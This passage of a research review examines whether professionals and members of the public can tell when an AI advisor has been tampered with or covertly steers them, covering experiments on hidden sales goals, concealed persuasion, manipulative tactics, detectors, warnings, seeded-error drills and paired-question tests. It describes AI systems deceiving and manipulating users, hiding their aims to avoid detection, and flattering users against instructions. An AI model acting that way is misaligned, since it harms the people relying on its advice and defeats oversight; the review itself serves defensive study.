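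The experiment tested cadets rather than serving officers, and it did not involve a language model or tampering. There is even less evidence on people already in the job. Kahn and colleagues describe behavioral research on automation bias in the military as limited. In surveys they cite, some military groups trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how to use it. Those surveys measured attitudes, not whether respondents would catch a bad recommendation.

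Military personnel using older systems have both trusted automation when it was wrong and rejected it when it was right. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot missile systems killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an automated aid made an error, and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the error more likely to be fatal. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training officers only to be suspicious of machines would prepare them better for situations like the Patriot accidents but worse for ones like the Vincennes.

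Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An advisor corrupted on only one topic is close to the constantly accurate kind, since it gives sound answers about everything else.

### How the work differs from medicine

Doctors sometimes have patients who lie, but intelligence analysts and officers face adversaries who work to deceive them and would have an obvious motive to tamper with an AI advisor or the documents it reads. Analysts are therefore trained to be more suspicious, which ought to help. But under their standards, they apply that suspicion mainly to sources, and checking sources doesn't reveal what an advisor has left out. Having an adversary also makes a strange answer harder to interpret, because the advisor may be corrupted, the enemy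 may have planted a false report, or something surprising may really have happened.

Secrecy reduces the number of people who might notice corrupted advice. A classified advisor might have a few hundred users, who can't complain about its answers online, as users of ChatGPT, Grok and Claude did in 2025, or compare them with those another agency receives. They may have formal procedures for dissent, but they have to suspect something before they can use them. Outsiders also have difficulty checking the advice, because police or intelligence officers can decline to show them the underlying material. The leak in the Birmingham case led to the errors being exposed, but it was also a serious security failure, since the report contained sensitive intelligence that the police should have removed.

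Some military decisions leave almost no time to check AI advice. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to find and identify targets. An Army unit with 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. In the recent war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. The speed has military value, but far fewer people now handle the information and might notice a mistake. Doctors in emergency departments face similar time pressure. Much police and intelligence work is slower, though. West Midlands Police, for example, had weeks to check a claim about a football match.

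People in these professions also rarely find out whether the advice they followed was right. A doctor often learns whether a patient recovered, though one recovery proves little. The police in Birmingham could not learn whether Maccabi's fans would have caused serious disorder, because the ban kept them away. A consultant's client that invests in one clothing brand won't find out what the others would have earned. If a government acts on a warning and no attack follows, either the response worked or the warning was wrong. An advisor that consistently overstates threats could therefore seem reliable for years, because officials can credit their precautions each time nothing happens.

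## Can people tell when an AI is steering them?

Some researchers have given an AI a hidden aim and tested whether people notice it. These experiments resemble tampering more than studies of wrong diagnoses or an invented football match do, because the advice consistently leaned one way. But the participants were mostly members of the public choosing books or gadgets or forming opinions, and many of the hidden aims were commercial. The results are therefore good evidence about steering in general, but only indirect evidence about professionals using an AI advisor that has been tampered with.

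### Choosing a book

The largest experiment on whether people detect commercial steering took place in early 2026. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalog of about 5,500 real titles. Software secretly chose a random fifth of the titles they saw to be sponsored, so uninfluenced readers would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

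Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot had four versions that differed in how they promoted the sponsored books.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Search page, sponsored books first** | 22.4% | 2.9% |
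| **Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions** | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| **Chatbot told to persuade** | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| **Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels** | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| **Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it** | 40.7% | 9.5% |

To measure detection, the researchers first asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favored. Their score was the share of those books that were sponsored, so someone who named two books and was right about one scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Detection accuracy is the average of these scores.

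Most people didn't suspect the chatbot of bias, but those who did could usually identify books it was promoting. Of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Of those who used the chatbot that concealed its persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored.

Some people will suspect bias in any system, so the 14.6% should be compared with a false alarm rate. The study has no true false alarm rate because every group saw some kind of promotion. The closest substitute is the chatbot with neutral descriptions, whose scores imply that about 10% of its users reported bias. Users were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to suspect the concealing chatbot as the neutral one, so a manager would have learned very little from a single complaint of this kind.

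The persuasive chatbot rarely made up facts. It praised the sponsored books, described them at greater length, and added caveats to the others or described them flatly. Salvi and colleagues found that disparaging the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praise did, but they didn't test each tactic separately to see which caused the effect. In the invented hospital, an advisor could favor product B in the same way by mentioning a real drawback of A or C each time and leaving out B's drawbacks.

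The participants also seemed content with their choices. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. Even after the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. Keeping the book may have been reasonable, since the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. Still, a lack of regret is poor evidence that a user wasn't steered.

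### When the promoted option is worse

People might be more alert if following the advice would hurt them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with the 233 people who, as Nonalgorithmic described, thought highly of their advisors. Each person considered three made-up problems about either spending money or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend. Every problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. In the financial problems, one harmful option resembled an online scam, with a low price and few or no reviews.

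Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral version of the model tried to help. A second version secretly aimed to move the person toward a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial: shifted to a harmful option** | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
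| **Financial: called the AI helpful** | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| **Financial: mentioned an ulterior motive** | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional: shifted to a harmful option** | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| **Emotional: called the AI helpful** | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| **Emotional: mentioned an ulterior motive** | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The researchers counted participants who mentioned unprompted that the AI might have an ulterior motive when describing their overall impressions, so others may have had suspicions they didn't write down. The figures are therefore a poor measure of private suspicion, but a fairly realistic measure of how often people would voice it, since hospitals don't normally ask doctors after each conversation whether they suspected the software.

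The list of tactics did not make the AI more effective, but it may have made the steering easier to spot in financial problems. The groups were small, though. The percentages are consistent with groups of 38 people, which would mean 5 people mentioned an ulterior motive without the list and 11 with it. All the problems were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by trusting the AI.

Steering also deprived people of good advice. In financial problems, people shifted toward the best option in 31.7% of cases with the neutral AI, compared with about 5% with the other two AIs. A user who never sees the neutral version has no way to notice this loss.

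### Suggestions while writing

AI can also influence professionals when they use it to draft text. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested an assistant that suggested how to finish sentences. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, and the researchers had set the assistant to favor one side.

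People who used an AI assistant moved toward its views by almost half a point on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even those who accepted none of its suggestions shifted toward its views. About three quarters of users called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

People who called the suggestions reasonable may have been right. One suggested ending was that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, a familiar argument that many lawyers accept. The suggestions were biased because they kept supporting the same side.

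The assistant had more influence than the same suggestions presented as ordinary text, partly because people worked the biased views into their own writing. An intelligence analyst who drafts an assessment with such an assistant may come to hold the advisor's view and defend it as their own. A supervisor would then take it for the analyst's considered opinion and see no sign of its source. But these were opinions on political questions, measured soon after writing, and an analyst with evidence to weigh may be harder to persuade.

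### Does concealment make steering weaker?

Steering is easier to notice when an AI pushes harder. In the book experiment, the openly persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, and detection accuracy rose by 14 points. With the chatbot that concealed its persuasion, the increases were 14 and 6 points. Concealment therefore removed about 60% of both the extra influence and the extra detection.

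The chatbot seems to have hidden its aim mostly by pursuing it less. When told to conceal it, the chatbot tailored its pitch to the reader less often and described the other books more fairly. Such differences statistically accounted for nearly all of the lost influence. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a study of sales assistants, found the same pattern. Models pushed a sales goal in 54.1% of their replies when they pursued it openly and in 26.2% when told to hide it. The share was 41.6% when the model had to write like a caring friend, but only 21.4% when it had to stick to plain facts in a neutral tone, the style most professionals would expect from an advisor.

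This trade-off gives users some protection, but not much against a patient attacker. A 14-point effect is slightly larger than the tilt toward product B in the invented hospital. A company that profits from every prescription might accept an effect of that size if it lasted for years.

The trade-off also may not apply everywhere. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, money and health. Their studies had 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, some of whom read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave the other only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

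In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained such a tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. On most measures, both versions influenced people more than the cards did, and they didn't differ significantly from each other. The tactics did matter for some financial and health outcomes. In health, the second version was less effective than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned toward. Akbulut and colleagues measured influence, not detection, so their results don't show whether the second version's influence was harder to notice. But they do show that a user can't judge how strongly an AI is influencing them by counting its obvious tricks.

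### Noticing and resisting

Someone who notices steering may follow it anyway. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Britain chose between two Haruki Murakami novels after talking to a GPT-4 shopping assistant. The assistant had instructions to favor one novel subtly, without lying. About 36% of participants would have made the opposite choice if the assistant had favored the other novel.

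When asked afterwards, 61% of participants said the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of these knew which novel it favored. That is far more than in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, but Werner and colleagues made detection easier by telling participants beforehand that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and by offering a bonus for correct answers to the questions about steering. They also had no group with a neutral assistant, so it is unclear how many people would have said yes even if the assistant had not steered them.

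The steering still had a significant effect on participants who noticed it, though perhaps a somewhat smaller one. However, the researchers asked about steering only after people had chosen, and some may not have thought about it until they read the question. Noticing the steering before choosing might still help.

Following advice from a biased source can also be sensible. If a salesperson describes one of two novels as short and funny, a customer may want it for those qualities, even knowing that the salesperson earns a commission. To correct for the bias, the customer would need to know what the salesperson left out about the other novel. A doctor who suspects that an advisor favors one drug has the same difficulty, because that drug may still be right for the next patient.

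People can also resist steering without reporting that they noticed it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the chatbot tried to influence them, for instance by flattering them or favoring a brand. In the work task, it suggested including internal messages and clients' names in the presentation. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten.

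Some participants saw a cartoon dog beside the chat that barked when a separate model detected manipulation, and showed a question that they could dismiss. This group followed the chatbot's steering 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people without the dog. In the group with the dog, 13% chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 50% of those without it. But the group with the dog flagged hardly any more messages and reported no greater awareness of manipulation. The dog had already pointed out the suspicious messages, so they may have seen no need to flag them again.

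The warning may have worked by making people warier of everything the chatbot said. The detector caught about 87% of the planned manipulations, but it also flagged about 23% of the other messages. The compliance figures cover only decisions where the chatbot was steering, so a person who had started refusing more suggestions, good or bad, would look well protected. In a hospital, that wariness could lead staff to reject good advice.

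### Labels and warnings

Telling people about the steering did not clearly reduce it in the book experiment. The warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. With groups this size, the true effect could be anything from a slight increase to a drop of about 12 points, and even a 12-point drop would leave most of the steering in place.

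The labels roughly doubled detection accuracy, but only to 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments. Some participants may also not have counted openly announced promotion as "bias", in which case the score understates what they knew.

People often don't notice labels on advertisements in a chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some versions of the chatbot worked advertisements into the answers. When these versions carried a "Sponsored" icon, about half of the users said they hadn't noticed it. Between 67% and 88% of the people who got advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but many didn't recognize them as advertising. One said, "I felt like it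 was just giving suggestions." With GPT-4o, users rated answers with unlabeled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements.

In the writing experiments, telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they used it, did not reduce the shift in their views either. Such a warning gives writers little to act on, because it doesn't identify which thoughts they would have had without the assistant.

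A more specific warning worked much better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans seek advice from an AI that secretly steered them toward a harmful belief, for instance about managing money. After the third reply, half of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on a tag marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a tagged reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its hidden aim. On a scale from 0 to 100, the warned users' beliefs moved 3.3 points toward the AI's goal, compared with 15.3 points for those without warnings.

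This is strong evidence that people can resist steering when someone shows them where it occurs and what its purpose is. But the warnings relied on information that a real user would not have. The AI had to plan its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the warning system read the plan. A vendor that had secretly biased its advisor would be very unlikely to share these plans.

Smith and colleagues first tried to detect the tactics from the conversation alone. Two of the researchers separately labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, while a language model's labels barely matched theirs. If researchers looking for manipulation can't label it consistently, a busy user has little chance of identifying it reliably.

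Automated detectors can do better if they are trained on the right examples. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, a detector trained on openly pushy replies did much worse on concealed ones, but a detector trained on concealed replies recognized them well. A hospital would therefore need examples resembling the steering its own advisor might use, and these are hard to get when nobody knows what form that steering would take.

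Even people who got the warnings asked about manipulation or accused the AI of having an agenda in only 4.6% of their messages. They were about six times as likely to dispute what the AI said, for example by pointing out that its advice didn't suit their circumstances. Professionals are also used to reviewing the content of advice rather than the motives behind it.

### Would professionals do better?

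Professionals have some clear advantages over the people in these experiments. The book buyers were choosing among novels they mostly hadn't read, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. A doctor knows the main alternatives to a drug and can consult a guideline or a pharmacist. Professionals also have more at stake than someone choosing a novel, and they may pay more attention because a bad decision can harm a patient or end a career.

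Knowledge helps most when the promoted option is out of place. In *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) suggest looking for an unfamiliar brand, a mention that doesn't make sense, or an abrupt change of tone. A cardiologist would quickly notice an obscure supplement in a treatment plan, but none of these signs would reveal that product B was being promoted.

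In other ways, professionals may be easier to steer. Shoppers know that shops want to sell them things, yet many still failed to spot the promotion. A doctor whose hospital has chosen and paid for an advisor has less reason to expect a hidden commercial interest. Practice Fusion's users presumably didn't expect one. The doctor may also have used the advisor for months and found it reliable on other topics, whereas these experiments usually lasted under an hour. Longer use could instead help people notice a pattern, but none of the experiments tested this.

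In the neurocritical care trial, which offers the most direct evidence, about a quarter of the physicians who made a harmful decision reported something unusual about the AI. That is close to the 22% of book buyers who reported bias in the openly persuasive chatbot, although the two studies asked different questions. The physicians' expertise may have helped them see that something was wrong, but only about 1% of those who made a harmful decision suspected that the AI was steering them.

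## What helps an individual professional notice?

The physicians in the neurocritical care trial had no special method for spotting a manipulative AI. Other professionals might do better with habits such as writing down a decision before reading the advice, or asking the same question twice with one name changed. Researchers have tested several of these habits, but mostly with ordinary errors and often on members of the public. Only one of the main experiments, about emergency calls, used deliberately biased advice.

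Many of the results are also hard to interpret. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people deal with false answers from an AI. Nearly all measured whether people followed the answer, but few measured whether they became suspicious or checked anything. When an experiment measures only whether people followed the answer, a habit that merely makes them less willing to follow any advice looks like a success whenever the advice is wrong.

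### Deciding before reading the advice

Suppose a doctor in the hypothetical hospital writes down "drug A" before opening the advisor, which then recommends drug B. The doctor can see from the note that the advice would change the prescription. Without it, the doctor would have read a sound recommendation for a suitable drug and agreed.

One such disagreement means little, because the drugs are equivalent, but the doctor can count them. If the doctor chooses each drug a third of the time, for reasons unrelated to the advisor's, 100 patients would produce roughly these disagreements about product B:

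| | Doctor wrote A or C, advisor recommended B | Doctor wrote B, advisor recommended A or C |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral advisor** | 22 | 22 |
| **Tilted advisor** | 30 | 18 |

The notebook lets the doctor compare their own judgments with the advisor's on the same patients, but it works slowly. Collecting the 48 disagreements would take about a year, and if disagreements were equally likely to go either way, at least 30 of the 48 would still favor B about one time in 18. The tally also shows only that the doctor and the advisor lean differently. A doctor who, out of habit, rarely prescribes B would see a similar pattern with a neutral advisor.

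Nobody seems to have tested such a tally, but researchers have tested whether deciding first changes how people use advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked animal X-rays for 33 kinds of findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags immediately. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could then revise them.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Judging first therefore made radiologists less likely to follow the AI in general, and only slightly better at resisting its errors. Those who judged first revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses,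 or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, they must have ignored a lot of good advice.

Judging first didn't take noticeably longer, but the radiologists who did it were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. That is a bad sign for the notebook, which helps only if the doctor treats a disagreement as a reason to look further.

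The best trial with a language model slightly favors reading the AI's analysis before answering. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians scored 75% with their usual references and 82% after also reading the AI's analysis. Another group, who read the analysis first, scored 85%. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but the group that read the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

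The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone did about as well as the physicians who used it. Following its advice was usually right, so the trial can't show which order is better for catching bad advice. It does show the value of recording a first answer. Among physicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Nobody could have identified those 12 cases without the first answers.

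The physician can also influence the AI. The physicians who answered first then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to disregard those answers, but in a sample of 29 of these cases, its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48%, compared with 3% in 29 comparable cases where the AI had gone first. Everett and colleagues connect this to the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

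If a tampered advisor could read that a doctor had chosen option A, it could tailor its case for option B to that choice. The doctor should therefore write the decision somewhere the advisor can't read, which may rule out the patient's record.

Professionals who write down a decision before seeing the AI's advice can still be swayed by it. The intensive care doctors in the study by Festor and colleagues all prescribed a dose before seeing the AI's, and many then adjusted theirs toward it.

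### Asking for information instead of a recommendation

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the wording of biased advice changes its influence. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

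The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. They also trained a language model, GPT-2, to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, which took only 2,000 short example sentences. Some participants saw its output as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a flag only if the model had marked the call for risk of violence.

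Clinicians working without AI showed no significant bias. The table shows odds ratios for clinicians who saw the biased model's output. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a higher ratio means greater odds of calling the police.

| | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|
| **African-American man, compared with a white man** | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| **Muslim man, compared with no mention of religion** | 1.49 | 0.79 |
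| **Model suggested police, compared with medical help** | 2.82 | 0.87 |

The instruction strongly influenced clinicians, but the flag had no significant effect. The evidence is clearest in the last row, where the margins of error for the two wordings don't overlap. They do overlap in the first row, so the flag may not have removed the racial bias entirely. Flags from an unbiased model did influence clinicians, with an odds ratio of 1.57, so they weren't ignoring flags altogether.

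The study by Adam and colleagues is unusually relevant because the bias was deliberate, affected only some cases and often produced a defensible suggestion. Clinicians resisted the biased flags, but the study doesn't show that they noticed the bias. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, some clinicians noticed the bias after only eight calls, but the researchers didn't ask them whether they had.

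A doctor could use this result by asking how A, B and C differ for a particular patient, instead of which one to prescribe. Nobody has tested whether this would help with a conversational advisor, and there is good reason to doubt it. *Owning Decisions* argues that a system that only describes a situation isn't neutral either, because its information can still favor certain goals. The chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment steered people mostly with true statements, and an advisor that describes three blood thinners could do the same.

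### Forcing people to think

Software can also make people think before they accept advice, through features that designers call cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them, using data from 199 people recruited online. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. One design hid the AI's suggestion until people clicked a button, another made them decide before seeing it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. The simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

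When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion and explanation picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With forcing, the figure was 27%, and without any AI it was 49%. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a simple delay may work about as well as requiring people to decide first.

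Across all meals, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. This implies that forcing made them roughly five points worse when the AI was right. That difference could be chance, but a real loss of that size would matter in a hospital where nearly all the advice is sound.

Participants found the systems with forcing more complex but weren't significantly less willing to use them. The people who most liked and trusted the AI tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital shouldn't choose between designs by asking staff which one they prefer. Forcing directly adds only a modest amount of time. A 30-second wait for each of 20 recommendations adds ten minutes to a doctor's day.

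Later tests are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people in Britain and the United States review AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third had to do both.

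People who identified assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than people who considered changes. But neither exercise, nor the two together, did significantly better than no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend the assumptions exercise, which seems too generous, because when they adjusted for differences between participants, people who did that exercise judged the drafts less accurately than people who did none. Participants rated considering changes as the more helpful exercise, although the people who did it missed the most errors.

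Forcing methods have also failed in a more professional setting, decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that, in a study with 373 participants, three such methods did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The methods were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

All these studies used errors that a thoughtful person could find by looking harder, which isn't true of the tilt toward product B.

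### Practice with seeded errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. This is a problem for people who review AI advice, and also for airport security staff, because bombs are even rarer than bad recommendations. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when 2% of images contain a target, instead of 50%, people look at fewer objects in each image and become less inclined to report a target.

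Many countries require airports to counter this with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. A screener who reports one learns immediately that it was a test. Airports also use the results to decide who needs more training. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that the pictures sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the practice less useful.

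Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students who searched for rare letters among similar shapes. Adding trials that always contained a letter helped students find more of the rare letters in the ordinary trials, raising the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment. The false alarm rate did not increase, so the improvement didn't come from simply reporting letters more often.

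However, when students were looking for both T and O but the extra trials contained only one of them, they got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra trials, which may explain the difference. If the same is true of AI advice, practicing on wrong doses will help doctors catch wrong doses but won't help them notice that an advisor favors a drug.

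In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organizations secretly put mistakes into AI advice to see whether staff reject them, much as companies send fake scam emails to their own employees. Managers would first decide what kind of mistake to plant and assess the risk. Afterward they would correct any harm, explain the drill to staff, and warn or retrain those who missed the mistake. Nobody seems to have tested this on professionals who use AI advisors.

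The doctor in the earlier calculation received 20 recommendations a day and caught 70% of the bad ones, but only 1.4% of the doctor's alarms were real. If the hospital replaced one recommendation each working day with a seeded error, about 43% of the alarms would be correct. The doctor would have more reason to keep objecting because the objections would often be justified.

But the doctor would also miss about 66 seeded errors a year, and the hospital would have to intercept every one before it reached a patient. Hunter and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest that doctors could suspend drills when the risk is too high. For nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

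Drills may also put people off a useful tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of an AI's diagrams and found that their 577 participants used the AI less when they saw more errors. Hunter and colleagues worry that staff might switch to AI systems their employer doesn't monitor, or become anxious about being tricked.

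Drills can also lead staff to dismiss real tampering, because once they know that their employer plants mistakes, they may assume that any strange recommendation is a drill. And an attacker could take over the system that inserts the mistakes. A hospital that runs drills therefore needs to record every mistake it plants, so that it can quickly tell a doctor who reports something odd whether the hospital planted it.

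### Checking outside the conversation

Opening a cited source is the most obvious outside check. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources, whereas explanations alone could make them rely on wrong answers more. A likely reason is that sources can make an answer easier to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less work than solving the problem alone. A link to the right page of a guideline makes checking that easy, but a list of twelve trials probably doesn't.

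A professional who opens a cited source can see whether it exists and supports the claim. This would expose invented citations, which courts in several countries have punished lawyers for submitting, but not an advisor that cites only the real clinical trials that favor one treatment.

A user can detect that sort of preference with a paired question, asking the advisor the same thing twice and changing only a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. Adam and colleagues tested their participants this way by changing only the race or religion in a call summary.

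Suppose a doctor suspects that the hospital's AI advisor favors drug B over drug C. The doctor invents a patient and describes two drugs. One is taken once a day but causes slightly more stomach bleeding, and the other is taken twice a day and causes slightly less. In version 1 of the question, the once-daily drug is called B and the twice-daily drug is called C. Version 2 is identical except that the names are swapped.

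| Answer to version 1 | Answer to version 2 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| B, once daily | C, once daily | The description decided the answer |
| C, twice daily | B, twice daily | The description decided the answer |
| B, once daily | B, twice daily | The name may have decided the answer |
| C, twice daily | C, once daily | The name may have decided the answer |

One pair of answers proves nothing, because a language model's answers vary. Everett and colleagues found that their system could give different physicians different diagnoses for the same case. An advisor that chose at random would recommend B in both versions a quarter of the time, so the doctor should ask each version several times. If the doctor asks each five times and gets B every time, chance is a very poor explanation, because random choices would produce ten Bs only once in 1,024 attempts.

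The doctor should ask each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. They should also use their normal work account, because the hidden instruction or planted memory may exist only there. If B and C are real drugs, the advisor may recognize that one description is false, so it helps to add a third version that calls them "drug 1" and "drug 2".

The test works well for strong preferences. In four cases in the Mount Sinai study of drug ads, models went from never choosing a drug to always choosing it, and a few pairs would have revealed that. But the tilt in the invented hospital is much weaker. If it carried over to this test, the advisor would recommend B in about six answers out of ten instead of five. The doctor would need about 130 answers for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split, so the test would be better run by software.

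Even if a paired question reveals a clear preference, it can't show what caused it. Finding no preference doesn't rule out tampering, because a tampered advisor might favor one option only for certain patients, or behave normally when a question looks like a test. Still, a paired question is one of the few checks that can reveal a preference between two good options even if the doctor doesn't know which is better.

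### Losing the skill to notice

Deciding first, checking a source and recognizing a seeded error all depend on the professional's skill, which relying on an AI may weaken. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark possible growths on the video while the doctor works.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied procedures done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had started using such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, which had a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But nobody had randomly chosen which procedures would use AI, so the later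 patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and seasonal changes could also have played a part.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

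The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The AI also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss.

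This is weak evidence that AI damages skill, and it covers only spotting growths on a screen with systems nobody had tampered with. Professionals who use an advisor for nearly every case are probably most at risk, but neither study followed such a group.

People can also learn to make an AI's mistakes themselves. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted samples of cells with help from a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one type. In the next phase, those who hadn't been warned about its errors misclassified that type 24% of the time, compared with 6% for people who had never had its help. Practice Fusion's users may have been affected in a similar way, as their extra opioid prescribing continued after the alert ended.

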